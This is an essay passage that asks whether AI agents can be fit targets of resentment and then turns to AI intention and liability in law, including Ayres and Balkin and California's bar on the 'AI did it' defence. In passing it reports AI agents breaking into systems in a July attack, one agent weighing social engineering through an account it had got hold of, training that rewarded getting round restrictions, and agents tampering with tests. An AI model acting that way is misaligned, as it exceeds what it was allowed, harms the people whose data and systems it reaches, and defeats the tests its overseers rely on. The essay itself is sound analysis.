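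Formosa and colleagues think that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, because they pursue objectives set by people and can't adapt to the world as living things do. They add that a fully autonomous agent could examine and change its values. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. On the standard view they describe, a moral agent must also be conscious, since it has to deliberate and understand moral requirements.

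The July attack makes part of this argument look weaker. The agents adapted quickly to one another and to their surroundings, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. No person had given them that aim, but OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar attempts to get round restrictions, so the aim had some basis in their training. The comparison with oppression doesn't settle whether we can blame them. Robert Harris's terrible childhood makes us hesitate to blame him, but we don't put him in the same category as the bear.

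The best case for treating some future system as a fit target of resentment starts from Watson's suggestion that blame is a demand, which makes sense only if its target could understand it. During the attack, one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had got hold of, and asked the other agents for their consent. It dropped the idea after one objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. Another agent refused to join because the attack was malicious. This looks like making a moral objection and responding to one. If a system did this reliably, and kept to what it had accepted even when nobody was checking, addressing a demand to it would no longer seem pointless. Formosa and colleagues allow that a future system might have a limited kind of moral agency without being conscious. They think nobody could wrong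 such an agent, since only conscious beings can be wronged.

One could object that resentment demands more than better behaviour. If someone treads on your hand out of contempt, you want him to see what he did to you and feel sorry about it. A system without feelings could apologise and never do it again, and you still wouldn't have got what you wanted. It is also hard to say whom we would be resenting. The agents were separate runs of two models, and each run lasted a few days at most. The run that broke in no longer exists, and resenting the model would mean also resenting the run that refused to take part.

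I think this second argument is stronger for now, though that depends partly on how we build these systems. An agent with a lasting memory and a record of its own promises would be easier to identify, but it might still feel nothing. The evidence for the other side is also thin, because Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what the agents did. In one respect the agents are more like the child than the bear, since we can sometimes correct them by giving them reasons. But we exempt the child from resentment even though he may really bear us ill will, and we don't know whether the agents have any will towards us at all. OpenAI locked the model away, tightened its controls and changed how it trains its models. Strawson called this the objective attitude, and I find it hard to see what resentment would have added.

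### Intentions in law

Courts can't wait for philosophers to decide whether AI systems have intentions, because many laws make liability depend on intention. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape liability by using an AI program to do something that creates liability only when done with a guilty state of mind. They propose two remedies that the law already uses elsewhere. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program took reasonable care. Either way, people and companies have to answer for the harm, and they can't lower their duty of care by replacing a human with a machine.

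Suppose someone asks a language model to list a politician's crimes and it invents some. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a model. They would ask whether the company designed and tested the model with reasonable care, as we might ask about a faulty product. A user who wrote the prompt to get damaging material, true or not, and then published the result would still be liable under the ordinary rule.

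The rule about public figures is demanding because otherwise the fear of a lawsuit might stop people from saying things that are true and important. Ayres and Balkin argue that programs don't need this protection, since they have no liberty to lose and can't be frightened into silence. But their makers can be frightened, and a company might train its model to say nothing critical about any living politician, which would be a loss to its users. Ayres and Balkin hope that a standard of reasonable care is flexible enough to avoid this.

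When a court presumes an intention, it reaches a verdict without claiming to have found a state of mind, much as Hart described in 1949. Geach's objection doesn't apply, because the presumption isn't offered as an account of what "intend" means. But a presumption may treat an agent that set out to fool the programmer the same way as one that made a foreseeable blunder. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They think this can have the practical effect of legal personhood without making such systems legal persons.

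California has dealt with the narrower question of whether a defendant can say that the AI did it by itself. Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* says that a defendant who is sued after developing, modifying or using AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which contains this rule, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation.

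Hart and Honoré pointed out that when one person gives another the opportunity to do harm, and the other freely and deliberately does it, we usually don't say that the first person caused the harm. A company that blames an autonomous AI is asking the court to treat the AI like that second person. California's law rules out this defence without denying that an AI can act autonomously, and as Alvarez and Hyman might say, an event can have more than one cause.

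The law doesn't by itself make the company liable, though. The patient would still have to prove her case, and the company could still offer evidence about causation or about what it could have foreseen. Although "the agent did it" would not be a defense, the company could argue that nobody could have known the agent would edit the tests. This is step 3 of Matthias's argument, and the company would now need evidence for it. That would be hard to show, since researchers have published many examples of agents tampering with tests.

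All this assumes that the patient can find somebody to sue. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. They have always acted through human beings whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable person responsible for it. She thinks making it a legal person is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this problem. A guardian can appear in court for a river that is a legal person, but if an agent is running on rented computers and nobody can trace its owner, making it a legal person won't reveal who the owner is.
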